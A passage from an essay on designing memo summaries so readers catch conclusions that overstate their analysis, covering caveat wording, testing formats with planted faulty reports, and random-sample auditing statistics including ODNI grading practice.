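Now the reader only has to notice that 34% is not "likely", which takes no arithmetic. Some would still miss it, since people in Kim and colleagues' experiment mostly followed answers that contradicted the explanations given with them. This version also includes an action for the administrator, booking a haulier. It gives the improved chance as 56% because "22 points higher" would require the kind of sum that confused Rosenbaum's readers.

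The five-item version can also make matters worse if the AI system averages its three estimates instead of multiplying them. The second line will then read "Chance: 70%", and an administrator will have even less reason to doubt the conclusion. The version with separate steps is safer in this case because it contains no false total. The total should therefore come from a numeric check wherever possible.

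All three versions fail if the reader stops after the first sentence, so the best place for the number is in that sentence: "The scanner has about a one in three chance of arriving by March." A writer who has to start this way can hardly go on to call delivery likely, and the number has a better chance of being kept if someone shortens the memo again.

### The cost of extra lines

Reading the other 43 words of the five-item summary takes about 11 seconds. Over a thousand memos, that adds up to about three hours, the time needed to read one full analysis under the earlier assumptions. The extra reading is probably worthwhile if it exposes even one serious mismatch in those thousand memos.

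The bigger danger is that people stop reading these summaries. Sharp and colleagues found that readers consistently wanted brief summaries, and one of Virk and Liu's participants, a marketing manager, said many decision-makers "would like to just see summary points with recommendations". If a new format doubles each reader's chance of noticing a fault but more than half of them stop reading it, readers will catch fewer faults overall than they did with the old format.

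Readers also learn to skip any line that never changes. Virk and Liu's highlighted warning was the same for all eight questions, so it didn't show people where to look. Their study had no group without it, so the warning may have helped a little, but people still missed serious flaws. A simple rule is to delete any caveat that would be equally true of every other memo, such as "Each step carries some risk of delay." "No haulier has confirmed a vehicle" should stay, because it applies to this delivery and an administrator can act on it.

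Requiring five items in every memo could produce empty caveats. If a routine memo has no serious evidence against its conclusion, the writer should be able to write "none found" instead of inventing an objection. Someone should occasionally check that these entries are true.

### Testing a format with planted mismatches

A summary format should get a quick, informal test before any formal trial. Issues in Science and Technology recommends showing a message to a few people who resemble its intended readers and asking them to put it in their own words. If several administrators read the scanner summary and reply that the scanner will probably arrive by March, that is enough to show the format has failed.

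To find out how often a format exposes faults, an organisation has to know where the faults are. The simplest way is to put them there:

1. Collect real reports that two people have read in full and found sound.
2. Rewrite the bottom line in a known share of them, say one in four, so that the analysis no longer supports it. Include all five kinds of mismatch.
3. Prepare every report in each format and randomly assign readers to formats.
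4. Give readers their usual workload and ask what they would decide and whether they would question the report.
5. Compare the formats on hit rate, false-alarm rate and reading time.

The false-alarm rate shows whether a format makes faults easier to see or only makes readers more suspicious. If a new format raises the hit rate from 30% to 60% and the false-alarm rate from 10% to 30%, discrimination (d′) barely changes, from 0.76 to 0.78.

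Such tests need many readings. Rosenbaum and colleagues calculated that they would need 58 people per group to detect a rise in correct answers from 50% to 75%. To detect the same rise in the hit rate, a test would need about 58 readings of faulty reports for each format. If one report in four is faulty, that means 232 readings per format, and at a more realistic one in twenty it means 1,160. A higher rate of faulty reports reduces the number of readings needed, but it probably makes people more alert than they would be in their jobs, which would inflate the hit rates. The comparison between formats should be less affected, because every group faces the same rate.

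The test should ask readers for a decision as well as their opinion of the format, because the infographic's readers liked it but didn't understand any more. If the planted reports circulate among real ones, someone also has to withdraw them before anyone acts on them, for example by booking hospital patients based on a test memo.

### Auditing a random sample

A planted-mismatch test measures how well readers catch faults but not how many faults real reports contain. To estimate that, someone has to read a random sample of reports in full. If 5% of reports are faulty, the chance that a sample of *n* reports contains no faulty ones is 0.95ⁿ. For 59 reports this is about 5%, so the sample has about a 95% chance of including at least one.

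This assumes the auditor recognises every fault in the reports they read. The required sample grows quickly if they miss some, or if faults are rarer.

| Share of reports that are faulty | Share of faults the auditor notices | Reports needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 5% | 80% | 74 |
| 5% | 30% | 199 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |

At three hours each, 59 reports take 177 hours, about a month's work for one person. If a thorough auditor found no faults in them, that would be fairly good evidence that fewer than 5% of reports are faulty. The sample is too small to measure the rate precisely. If the auditor found three faulty reports, the true rate could be from about 1% to 14%.

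US intelligence agencies already have procedures for grading reports. According to Riehle, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence takes a random sample of reports every year. Two people separately grade each report from 0 to 3 on the standards in Directive 203, agree on a grade, and pass it to a third person for review. The Defense Intelligence Agency does something similar twice a year, using graders from outside the division that wrote the report. Critics worry that a tired grader will look for superficial signs of quality, and researchers have found that grades vary widely unless graders train together.

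A report could also score well on clear argument while its conclusion slightly overstates its evidence. To find such mismatches, the auditor should read the analysis and draw a conclusion from it before seeing the report's own. The audited sample should include reports that passed the automatic checks, because otherwise nobody will learn what those checks miss.

ODNI's graders leave out one standard, accuracy, because it is so hard to judge. That is understandable for a forecast about a foreign government, but it means a shared error can pass the audit with full marks. Many of the facts behind ordinary advice are easier to check, so the auditor should also check them directly for some of the sampled memos, for example by calling the factory.
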